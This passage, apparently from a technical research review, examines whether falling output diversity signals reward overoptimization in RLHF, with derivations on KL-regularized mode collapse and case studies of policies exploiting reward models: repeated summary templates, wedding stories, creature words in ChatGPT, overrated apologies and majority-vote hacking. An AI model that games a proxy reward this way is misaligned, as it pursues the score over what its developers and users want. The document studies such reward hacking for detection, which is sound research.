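| KL divergence | 0 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 3.45 | 6.04 |
| Entropy, three outputs | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Entropy, 100 ordinary variants | 3.84 | 2.85 | 2.20 | 1.83 | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| Entropy, 100 ordinary and 100 good variants | 5.22 | 5.30 | 5.16 | 4.90 | 2.93 | 0.77 |

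Gold reward rises and then falls, as in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. It peaks near λ = 1.6, where the exploiting output still has a probability of only 5% and entropy is still rising. Entropy peaks near λ = 2.6. By then gold reward has dropped to about 0.25, below its starting value, so someone who waited for entropy to fall would stop this run far too late.

The fifth row splits the ordinary output into 100 equally likely variants with the same rewards. Gold reward, proxy reward and KL divergence don't change, because the variants gain and lose probability together. Entropy now falls from the start, through the whole period in which training improves the policy. The difference comes from the second term of the entropy equation. At λ = 0, each ordinary variant has a probability of 0.007, so the good output is the most likely single output, and the proxy favors it. With only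 three outputs, the ordinary one was the most likely, so rewarding the good one spread probability more evenly.

If the good output also has 100 variants, entropy is a much more useful warning. It stays within 0.15 nats of its starting value until gold reward peaks, then drops steeply as the single exploiting output takes over. This pattern depends on the ordinary and good outputs both being varied and the exploit being a single fixed output.

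Even then, we cannot tell from the entropy curve whether the output taking over is bad. If the gold reward of the "exploiting" output were 3 instead of −1, the proxy would be right about all three kinds of output, and the entropies in the table would stay the same. Gold reward would equal proxy reward and rise throughout, from 0.30 to 2.81. The rare output would be an unusually good answer that the reference policy almost never gave, and the policy would narrow because it had learned to give that answer.

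### How narrow the target is

Without a KL penalty, λ is in effect infinite. Korbak and colleagues point out that the best policy then puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or divides it among the answers that tie for the highest. They call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from two problems that can make it worse, poor exploration and a flawed reward. Poor exploration is not the cause, because a learner that had tried every answer would still end up with the same one. The collapse would also happen with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because its maximum would still be one answer, and people would still not want a model that gives only that answer.

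This last step depends on the task, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Someone who asks for a translation may care only about the best one. Korbak and colleagues reply that a model with a full distribution over answers can still express its uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. But if the gold reward scores one answer at a time, a policy that always gives the best answer gets the highest possible gold reward. The gold reward doesn't measure any harm the collapse does, so this kind of narrowing is not overoptimization in the sense of the proxy reward rising while the gold reward falls.

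Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues formally that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the solution under the penalty gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference policy could produce.

A probability above zero can still be far too small to matter, and this is the starting point for GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, later an ICLR 2026 conference paper. They set a stricter standard, on which a diverse solution must give high probability to every high-reward answer. To check whether the usual objective meets it, they compare two answers under the exact solution. The constant Z cancels, leaving

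log [π_λ(y₁) / π_λ(y₂)] = log [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] + λ · [r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)]

A difference in reward therefore becomes an exponential difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a penalty of τ = 0.001 as common. If the reference policy considers two answers equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 then makes the better one e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely. In practice, a sampler would never produce the other answer, although its probability is above zero. The dropped answer is slightly worse if the 0.1 reflects a real difference in quality and equally good if it is noise in the reward model, but the loss of diversity is the same.

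The effect is different when rewards are equal. Many reasoning tasks have a verifiable reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so all correct answers tie. The reward term in the formula is then zero, and any two correct answers keep the ratio they had under the reference policy, however strong the penalty is. For example, if the reference policy solves a problem by a common method 9% of the time and by a rare method 1% of the time, and fails otherwise, the exact solution under a very weak penalty uses the common method 90% of the time and the rare one 10%. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity, because weakening the penalty never raises the rare method's share relative to the common one's. The target may well be narrow by their standard, but the exact solution only preserves an imbalance that was already in the reference policy, so if correct methods disappear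 during a run, the loss has another cause.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, one value of the penalty makes two answers equally likely:

τ = [r̂(y₂) − r̂(y₁)] / [log π₀(y₁) − log π₀(y₂)]

GX-Chen and colleagues test this in a simulation with two high-reward answers. The first has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and the second has 1.0 and −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference flips at τ ≈ 0.13, and in the simulation it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

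Some researchers have hoped to avoid the problem by reversing the KL divergence, so that the penalty measures KL(π₀ ‖ π) instead. In statistics this direction has a reputation for spreading probability over every plausible region. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the solution for this penalty too:

π(y) = τ · π₀(y) / (Λ − r̂(y))

Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The concentration is much milder. If there are only two answers, equally likely at the start and 0.1 apart in reward, a penalty of τ = 0.001 gives odds of about 200 to 1, so the policy still almost always gives the higher-reward answer. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio.

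GX-Chen and colleagues then change the target and leave the training algorithm almost untouched. Their method picks one good answer z as an anchor and gives every other answer y above a quality threshold the reward

r̂(z) + τ · [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

The rarer a good answer is under the reference policy, the larger its bonus. In the exact solution, the bonus cancels the reference policy's preference among good answers, so they all become equally likely. When τ is small, the changes to the reward are small too.

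One experiment asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Under ordinary KL-regularized training with a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving a single number. With the modified reward, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the format, which is good evidence that the choice of target matters. The collapse under ordinary training is harder to explain by the target alone. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the untrained model already gave more often, but some settled on 2. With equal rewards, the exact solution never favors the answer that was less likely before training, so something else in the training process must have led those runs to 2.

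A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests against one reward model and scored it with another on a separate set of prompts. Under GRPO, the second model's score rose from 1.17 to 1.32 and the word-based diversity measure rose from 0.41 to 0.50, but semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.193. The answers therefore became more alike in meaning while their quality appeared to improve, although the two reward models may share some errors. With the modified reward, whose target is equally likely to produce every good answer, the second model's score reached 1.45 with one direction of the KL penalty and 1.60 with the other. The word-based measure also rose further, but semantic diversity was 0.186 and 0.193, no higher than under GRPO.

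### When the reward itself favors the familiar

So far, narrowing has needed no error in the reward. One specific error would cause it directly. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on recovering diversity through prompting, argues that human annotators prefer typical text. It cites psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be truer. If annotators carry this tendency into preference data, the reward model learns it. The paper uses an answer's log-probability under the base model as a stand-in for how typical it is, and writes the learned reward as

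r̂(y) = r(y) + α · log π₀(y) + noise

where α is the strength of the bias. Leaving out the noise and substituting this into the exact solution gives

π_λ(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + αλ) · exp(λ · r(y))

Raising probabilities to a power above one exaggerates their differences, as sampling at a low temperature does. With α = 0.1 and λ = 10, the power is 2. Two phrasings with equal gold rewards that the reference policy uses 60% and 40% of the time would then appear 69% and 31% of the time. Without the bias, they would keep the 60/40 split. The bias acts as a tiebreaker, so it matters most for prompts with many equally good answers, such as a request for a joke.

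The paper tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating on average. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

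These estimates are strong evidence of a preference for typical text, but they do not show how much outputs narrow. They use the average log-probability per token, while the power in the formula applies to the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole answer. At λ = 10, the power is 1.03 and the 60/40 split barely changes. At λ = 1,000, the weak penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues consider common, the power is about 3.9 and the split becomes roughly 83/17.

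It is also unclear how much of the preference is an error. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, better organized or more natural in tone, and that answer is probably also more typical. If it serves readers better, part of α · log π₀ belongs in the gold reward, and the resulting loss of diversity would be a side effect of giving people what they want.

Even where the bias is a pure error, it need not reduce gold reward. Among equally good answers, favoring the typical one raises the proxy reward and leaves average gold reward unchanged. Gold reward falls only if the typical answer is worse and the bias outweighs the difference in quality. Suppose the reference policy gives a stock answer with gold reward 0 in 90% of cases and a fresher answer with gold reward 0.2 in the other 10%. With α = 0.1, the bias toward the stock answer is 0.1 · log 9, or about 0.22, which slightly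 exceeds the fresh answer's advantage of 0.2. At λ = 100, the share of fresh answers has dropped from 10% to 1.5%, average gold reward from 0.02 to 0.003, and entropy from 0.33 to 0.08 nats. Here narrowing and overoptimization have the same cause and happen together, as they must if one is to be a sign of the other.

A monitor that samples only ordinary prompts will overstate how much diversity training has removed, because much of the variety that seems lost is still available from the trained model. A user can recover some of it by changing the prompt, for example by asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of one joke. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this method raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests, with no further training.

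### How far real training follows the formula

The results derived from the formula describe the solution to the training problem, which an actual run may never reach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and note that either can fail on its own. A policy may therefore be narrow because its target is narrow or because training approximated a broad target poorly.

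When the penalty is weak, a policy can match the target poorly and still score almost as well on the objective. The identity that proves the formula shows that a policy's shortfall on the objective is τ times its KL divergence from the target. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, suppose the target is an even split. A policy that always answers 1 has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from that target. At τ = 0.001, its shortfall is only 0.0007, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The even split still scores higher, but by so little that sampling noise can easily decide the outcome. This may be why some runs settled on the less likely number.

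Ordinary gradient training also has a bias toward whatever is already common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the maximization of average reward itself, which a KL penalty can only counteract. A small calculation illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that a policy has one adjustable logit (a score that sets a probability) for each answer, and that training follows the exact gradient of average reward with no penalty. The logit of answer i then changes at the rate

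π(i) · (reward of i − average reward)

Two correct answers have the same reward, but the more likely one has the larger factor π(i), so its lead grows. If two correct answers start at 60% and 20% and a wrong one at 20%, the ratio between the correct answers grows from 3:1 to about 10:1 by the time 99% of the outputs are correct. The exact solution would have kept the ratio at 3:1. The paper's remedy divides each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, which removes the more likely answer's advantage.

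*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that, however a policy changes, its entropy changes at the rate −Cov(log π, rate of change of log π). The entropy derivative above is the special case where λ plays the role of time. According to *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026), Cui and colleagues derived a version for single training steps, where the change in entropy is approximately the learning rate times −Cov(log π, advantage), computed over tokens. Entropy therefore falls when training reinforces tokens that are already likely. Gold reward does not appear in this version either.

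Measurements only partly support the token-level version. *Taming Extreme Tokens* tracked the covariance over 50 steps of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that a small fraction of tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of it. A fall in average entropy can therefore come from a few positions in the text. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations between predicted and actual entropy changes in several runs. The paper gives the optimizer as a possible reason, since the derivation assumes plain stochastic gradient descent and the runs used a different one. The sign of the covariance therefore plausibly explains the general direction in which entropy moves, but it predicts individual runs poorly.

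Bai and colleagues found that average reward in real RLHF runs grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues cite this finding and say that their Bayesian account does not yet explain it. The derivatives suggest an explanation. If the variance of the proxy reward stays near a constant σ² during training, the proxy reward gains λσ² and the KL divergence reaches λ²σ²/2, so the gain is σ · √(2 · KL). Other training paths could produce the same relation, so the match is only weak evidence that real runs stay close to the exact solution.

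Developers also often stop training before it converges, so the penalty they set may be a poor guide to how far the policy has moved. A run with τ = 0.001 that stops after a few hundred steps may be nowhere near odds of 10⁴³ to 1. The exact solution shows the direction in which continued training would move the policy. Its diversity when training stops also depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and which answers happened to be sampled.

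## Attractor outputs and how to trace them to a reward

Output can narrow because of a flawed reward, a correct reward or the training algorithm, so a fall in average diversity does not by itself show that the reward is flawed. An attractor output is a phrase, topic or format that recurs across unrelated prompts. It is easier to investigate because researchers can delete it from one answer, insert it into another, and compare the scores before and after each change.

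Some attractors do no harm, and some come from pretraining or supervised data. To blame a reward for one, four things should hold:

- **Recurrence:** the output appears across unrelated prompts, more often than in the reference policy's answers.
- **Reward preference:** the reward scores answers that contain it above matched answers that do not.
- **Independent judgment:** a better judge, one closer to the gold reward, does not share that preference.
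- **Removal:** the output fades when developers train without that reward.

In the exact solution to the training problem, a reward preference too small to notice in individual scores can produce an attractor. Let p be the share of a policy's answers to a prompt that contain the attractor, and let Δ be the average proxy reward of those answers minus the average of the rest. As the optimization strength λ grows, p rises at a rate equal to the covariance between containing the attractor and earning reward, which is p(1 − p)Δ, so the log-odds of the attractor, log[p / (1 − p)], rise at the rate Δ. With a constant Δ of 0.1, an attractor goes from one answer in a thousand to one in two by λ = 69, which corresponds to a KL penalty of about 0.014. The penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common is 14 times weaker.

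Δ includes the effect of everything that tends to accompany the attractor. If answers with a certain word are also funnier, and humor raises the reward, Δ is positive even if the word itself has no effect on the reward. The comparison therefore needs matched answers, and the cleanest match is the same answer with the attractor edited out.

Scoring the same matched answers with a better judge can give two results that indicate a fault in the reward. If the judge gives equal scores to answers with and without the attractor, training on the reward has produced a harmless habit. If the judge gives higher scores to the answers without it, the attractor lowers the gold reward as it spreads, which is overoptimization.

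The removal test requires a second training run from the same starting point, with the same data and settings but without the suspect reward. Such a run is expensive, and developers rarely report one. Researchers can avoid having to search for the cause by injecting a known bias into the judge, as the CHERRL experiments do.

### Stock answers from a model without RLHF

The term "attractor" comes from dynamical systems, where it means a state that a system converges to even after a disturbance. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher known as Janus, applied the term to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Janus compared it with davinci, an earlier model without that training.

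At a sampling temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 replied to "Are bugs real?" that there is no one answer to the question, in almost the same words each time. The tokens it sampled often had probabilities above 99%. Its answers to "Are AIs real?" followed almost exactly the same template.

Janus then rewrote part of the answer and let the model continue from there, to test whether it would return to the same template. In one trial, the rewrite included the claim that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance. The continuation was consistent with this claim but ended with exactly the same sentence as before, about each individual having to decide. Most small edits led back to the template, though at least one rewrite did not. Janus found no corresponding attractors in the base model, even at low temperature.

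Raising the sampling temperature did not restore the missing variety. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they still followed the template but soon broke down into nonsense. Some changes to the prompt worked better. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. But when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 also gave a relatively flat distribution.

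Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post and its title, but later added a correction because several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not train text-davinci-002 with RLHF. By then Janus had discussed the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

The correction removes the post's main evidence that reward training produces attractors. It is also a reason not to treat recurrence alone as a sign of overoptimization, because a model without RLHF had shown strong attractors. The observations of that model's behavior remain valid, as do two examples from other policies that OpenAI had trained against a reward.

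Human ratings may still have played a part. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, according to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a reply from researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company where Janus had also worked. Training a model to imitate highly rated answers also optimizes for the ratings, much as best-of-n sampling does. If raters liked cautious answers to odd questions, this could explain the output "there is no one answer", but it is harder to see why they would have preferred 97.

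The Conjecture researchers also found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, did not collapse to 97 on Janus's prompt. Across four prompts asking for a random number, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the fine-tuned models. They then revisited a story prompt that text-davinci-002 had kept ending with the narrator leaving. The base model, davinci, gave some version of that ending in six of ten completions at a temperature of 0.3, so instruction training may not have caused it.

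These results are good evidence against a general rule that RLHF narrows outputs more than other fine-tuning does, but weaker evidence about attractors. The entropy measurements cover only the choice of one number, and each entropy was uncertain because OpenAI's interface returned only some of the probabilities. The low temperature in the story test would itself have made completions more alike. The researchers also acknowledge that overoptimized policies have lower entropy.

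A commenter on the reply raised a more basic objection, that uncertainty about each next word can stay normal even when all of a policy's stories end the same way. They suggested comparing text embeddings of whole outputs instead. One of the researchers had already tried this but gave up because the embeddings placed similar completions far apart.

### Wedding parties and a template for complaints

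*Mysteries of mode collapse* includes an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. A team at OpenAI accidentally overoptimized a policy against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the policy's text ended up describing a wedding party. The transition to the wedding usually made sense, but at least once the policy ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

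It seems clear that weddings recur, although the team tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. A sentiment model plausibly scores weddings highly, but Janus reports no scores for otherwise similar stories without them. There is also no report of a test with a better judge or of a run without the sentiment reward. Janus says that, as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further.

Whether this counts as overoptimization depends on what the developers wanted. If they wanted only cheerful text, a wedding party may be an excellent answer, and the policy would be an example of the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe, in which a correct reward has a narrow maximum. If they wanted good stories that were also cheerful, the sentiment score was a poor proxy and the policy exploited it. We cannot tell which description is right because the gold reward is unspecified.

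In text-davinci-002, by contrast, different kinds of prompt led to different attractors. Based on this difference, Janus hypothesized that a policy may first acquire many local attractors, which merge into a global one as optimization continues. If so, the number of separate attractors at successive checkpoints should first rise and then fall. The post does not include these measurements.

The other example is much better documented. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model built from human comparisons. They trained several policies with different KL penalties against an early version of this reward model, then asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, human preference fell short of the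 reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were negatively correlated.

Stiennon and colleagues print eight summaries from a heavily overoptimized policy. The posts concern a broken fridge, a roommate who secretly collects rent, a delayed start in gymnastics and other everyday problems. All eight summaries contain a clause that begins with "despite" and ends in three question marks, followed by the phrase "negatively effecting" and the invented word "thoghtwise", sometimes split in two. They also all contain "dumbass" and "pls", and four use the misspelling "postponees". Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. Because the template repeats while the subject changes, a measure of topic would show more variety than a reader would notice.

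In this case the independent judges were people, and they disagreed with the reward model. But they compared whole summaries, so their ratings do not show how much harm the template did. The reward model may also have favored some other property of the text, such as its length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, a later, larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. Nobody reports rewriting an ordinary summary in the template and scoring both versions.

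The evidence on removal is indirect. The template is absent from the paper's printed samples of the supervised model, where reward training started. It is also absent from samples of the final RLHF models, but those used both a later reward model and milder optimization, so either change could explain the difference.

The samples also give little evidence of when attractors appear during optimization. They come from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model, whereas the best-of-n experiments of Gao and colleagues stopped near 10 nats. Policy training and best-of-n sampling need different amounts of KL divergence for the same gain, but 250 is still extreme. Without samples from around the peak in human preference, we can't tell from the template whether attractors appear early enough to serve as a warning.

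### Creature words in ChatGPT

The most detailed attempt to trace an attractor to a reward is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words in the check. The team found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

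The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its average response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it.

The system prompt could partly explain this, so OpenAI also looked at the training rewards. It compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

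This is the best direct evidence of a reward preference in any of the cases. It compares outputs for the same task, so differences between tasks cannot explain the preference. But an output that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was designed to encourage playfulness. Deleting the creature word and scoring the output again would show how much of the preference was due to the word. OpenAI does not report the size of the difference or the number of datasets.

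The words also spread to prompts where the reward did not apply. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same relative proportion with and without the Nerdy system prompt. OpenAI explains that a habit learned through reinforcement learning does not necessarily stay within the conditions where it was rewarded. Developers may then reuse the model's outputs as supervised training data, which reinforces the habit in later models. In the supervised data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and other tic words including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

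OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. The retirement was not a removal test, because the model had already learned from the reward. If former Nerdy users had started getting ordinary responses, mentions of creatures would have fallen by about two thirds with no change to the model.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to the instructions for Codex, its coding tool, telling the model not to mention such creatures. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that users noticed this line before OpenAI published its explanation. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the training data, but its report has no figures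 for a model trained after both changes.

The persistence in GPT-5.5 shows how a removal test can mislead. If a developer drops a reward but keeps supervised data written by models that the reward had already shaped, the attractor may survive, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the reward did not contribute to it. A fair test has to remove both the reward and the data it influenced. If the attractor then fades, another run that restores only one of them can show which mattered more.

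OpenAI contrasts this problem with bugs that show up as a failing evaluation or a spike in a training metric and can be traced to a specific change. The creature words appeared gradually without any such signal, and people noticed them by reading the outputs. OpenAI does not say whether its metrics included a measure of diversity, and it does not credit one with revealing the problem.

Because no evaluation failed, it is also unclear whether quality fell. OpenAI does not report how a better judge rated the creature words, and says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The case is strong evidence that a reward can produce an attractor, but not evidence of overoptimization in the sense of a falling gold reward.

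### Apologies that a reward model overrated

The last case comes from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained an apology. The policy persistently exploited this, and the training run collapsed.

The behavior described would pass the recurrence and reward-preference tests, but the paper supports it with only one example. The paper does not report how many prompts led to an apology, how much the apology added to the score or how a better judge rated the answers.

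Huang and colleagues also measured how similar hacking outputs are to each other, without saying whether these were the apologies. They took 100 prompts from a standard preference dataset and sorted the policy's answers to each one by hand, into eight that exploited the reward and eight normal ones. They then ran each prompt and answer through an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Averaging the model's last-layer hidden states (its internal numerical representation of the text) over all tokens gave one vector per answer, and they computed the cosine similarity between these vectors:

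| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Hacking with hacking | 0.67 |
| Normal with normal | 0.75 |
| Hacking with normal | 0.45 |

The hacking answers were far from the normal ones and slightly more varied. The sorting partly explains the gap between the groups, since people had picked answers for looking different, but it does not explain why the hacking answers varied more.

From these figures we can calculate what a diversity monitor would record as hacking spreads. If a share q of the answers are hacking answers, the average similarity is 0.67q² + 0.75(1 − q)² + 2 · 0.45q(1 − q). The average distance, one minus that value, is 0.25 when all answers are normal, rises to 0.42 when half are hacking answers, and falls to 0.33 when all are. An alarm for falling diversity would therefore not go off until more than half the answers were hacking answers. An alarm that compared each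 checkpoint with the start of training would never go off, because the average distance never drops below its starting value.

The calculation assumes that the hacking answers stay as varied as those in the sample, which may not hold late in training. Huang and colleagues write that answers become more homogeneous in the later phases of reinforcement learning. The comparison also covers only answers to the same prompt, so it cannot show whether the same apology recurs across prompts.

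The paper's main experiment comes close to a removal test. Its method updates the reward model during training, using the policy's hidden states as an extra input. For the Llama policy, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 28.4% to 34.5%. The paper doesn't report the number of apologies in either run, so we can't tell whether the attractor faded along with the flaw in the reward.

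### Counting a phrase and averaging a distance

None of the cases passes all four tests:

| Attractor | Recurrence | Reward preference | Independent judgment | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock answers of text-davinci-002 | Yes, on similar questions | Not measured | Not measured | Failed for RLHF, since it appeared without it |
| Complaint template | Yes, on Reddit posts | Not measured on matched summaries | Yes, for whole summaries | Indirect evidence |
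| Wedding parties | Yes, on fiction | Plausible but not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Creature words | Yes | Yes, in 76.2% of datasets | Not measured | Not yet shown |
| Apologies | Reported without counts | Reported without scores | Not measured | Not measured |

People's judgments show that quality had fallen by the time the complaint template appeared, but nobody isolated the reward's preference for the template. OpenAI measured a reward's preference for the creature words, but not their effect on quality. The case for either would be much stronger with its missing measurement, and both measurements would take little work compared with a new training run.

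A named attractor, such as a recurring phrase, is stronger evidence against a reward than a fall in average diversity because researchers can test its effect on the reward. They can delete the phrase from an answer, score the answer again, and estimate separately how the phrase affects the proxy reward and the gold reward. If they knew only that a policy's mean embedding distance had dropped from 0.40 to 0.30, they would not know what to delete.

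A count also reveals an attractor earlier than mean distance does. Suppose a share q of a policy's answers to different prompts are identical and all other pairs of answers are unrelated. The mean distance across prompts is then 1 − q². If an attractor grows from 0.1% to 5% of answers, its count rises fifty-fold, but the mean distance falls only from about 1 to 0.9975. Mean distance is even less sensitive to a small change like the one after GPT-5.1. A rise of 175% from 0.1% would take the count in 10,000 answers from about 10 to about 28, which is unlikely to be chance. The mean distance would change by less than 0.00001, even if all the answers with the phrase were otherwise identical.

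This method works only if someone knows which phrase to count. "Goblin" was on OpenAI's list because one researcher happened to notice it. A broader search could rank every phrase by how much more often the policy uses it than the reference policy does, over many unrelated prompts. This search will also flag some phrases by chance. Among 10,000 phrases whose true frequency has not changed, a check with a 1% false-alarm rate flags about 100. Repeating the check for those 100 on new prompts would leave about one, few enough to test by scoring responses with and without the phrase.

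## Experiments that measure both diversity and true quality

Scoring answers with and without a phrase can show whether the phrase affects the reward. Testing the broader claim that diversity loss is a sign of overoptimization requires measurements over whole training runs. A direct test would record the proxy reward, the gold reward and output diversity at the same checkpoints in several runs, and report which changed first. It should include runs in which the gold reward never falls, to show whether diversity also drops without overoptimization.

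The runs also need different proxies. In the exact solution to the training problem, diversity depends on the reference policy, the proxy and the optimization strength, not the gold reward. A study with a single proxy cannot show whether bad rewards narrow a policy more than good ones. Researchers can test this better by training the same model on the same prompts twice, once with reliable labels and once with flawed ones.

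Diversity often declines gradually from the first step, so whether it "fell" before or after the gold reward peaked depends on the threshold chosen. Suppose that diversity drops in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.5 over 1,000 steps and that the gold reward peaks at step 600. An alarm set at a 20% loss goes off at step 400, 200 steps before the peak, while an alarm set at a 40% loss goes off at step 800, 200 steps after it. Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the peak can get either result, so they should choose it using some runs and test it on others.

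None of the following experiments meets all of these conditions.

### Supervised training, RLHF and best-of-n

Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-n sampling. They judged quality by GPT-4's preferences between outputs, which are separate from the reward model used to train the policy. The RLHF policies generalized better to new inputs than the supervised ones, especially when the inputs differed a lot from the training data, but their outputs were much less diverse by several measures.

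This result shows lower diversity alongside higher quality, so it is evidence of narrowing but not of overoptimization. It doesn't rule out overoptimization, because a policy that has passed its peak quality and lost half its gains still beats the supervised model it started from. Checkpoints from the middle of the run would be needed to show whether quality had once been higher.

The effect of the KL penalty is harder to reconcile with the claim that lost diversity is a sign of overoptimization. Developers use the penalty to limit overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues found that it works much like early stopping. In the summarization runs of Kirk and colleagues, a stronger penalty made the policy's outputs for each prompt less diverse. It should have made them more diverse if lost diversity closely tracked overoptimization. Assuming that the penalty limited overoptimization in those runs,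 a monitor that used low diversity as a sign of overoptimization would have ranked them in reverse order.

Best-of-n sampling provides another check, because it also overoptimizes when n is large but cannot collapse as a trained policy can. It can only return an answer that appears among the n draws, and the chance of an answer appearing is at most n times its probability under the reference policy. At n = 16, an answer that the reference policy gives once in a thousand attempts can make up at most 1.6% of the outputs. If the reference policy has 1,000 equally likely answers, best-of-16 selection leaves about as much diversity as 160 equally likely answers.

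The same bound applies to Gao and colleagues' largest experiment, at n = 60,000. If the selected answers are about as likely under the reference policy as ordinary ones, whole-output entropy can fall by at most log 60,000, or 11 nats. A 300-token answer with 0.7 nats of entropy per token has 210 nats in total, so the loss is at most about 5%. Semantic diversity could fall by a much larger fraction, since those 11 nats might all concern the topic or the opinion expressed. But overoptimization by best-of-n doesn't require a large fall in token entropy, so an entropy threshold taken from RLHF runs could easily miss it.

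### Rewards for agreement

A policy can hack some rewards just by narrowing its outputs. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method for training on problems without known answers, samples several solutions to each problem and treats the most common final answer as correct. Solutions that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The gold reward is correctness, and the proxy is agreement with the majority. A policy can earn the highest proxy reward by always giving the same final answer to a given problem, whether or not that answer is correct.

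Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, offer a proof that training on this reward drives the policy to its most frequent answer. Call that answer y*. With learning rate η, one step of gradient ascent changes log π(y*) by approximately

η · [π(y*) · r(y*) · ‖∇ log π(y*)‖² + Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y) · ∇ log π(y*)]

where the sum runs over all answers other than y*, and the gradients are with respect to the policy's parameters. If y* wins the vote, its reward is 1 and every other reward is 0. The sum then vanishes, and the remaining term is never negative. So log π(y*) rises at every step, and it cannot exceed zero, because no probability exceeds one. The proof concludes that log π(y*) converges to zero, which means that the policy ends up giving y* every time. If y* is wrong, the policy has hacked the reward.

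The argument has two gaps. One is that π(y*) must converge, because it keeps rising and cannot exceed 1, but it could converge to a value below 1. We can fill this gap in the simple case where each answer has its own adjustable logit, because ‖∇ log π(y*)‖² is then at least (1 − π(y*))². Suppose that π(y*) starts at p₀ and levels off at some L below 1. With small steps, log π(y*) would keep rising at a rate of at least p₀(1 − L)² and eventually pass zero, which is impossible, so π(y*) must converge to 1.

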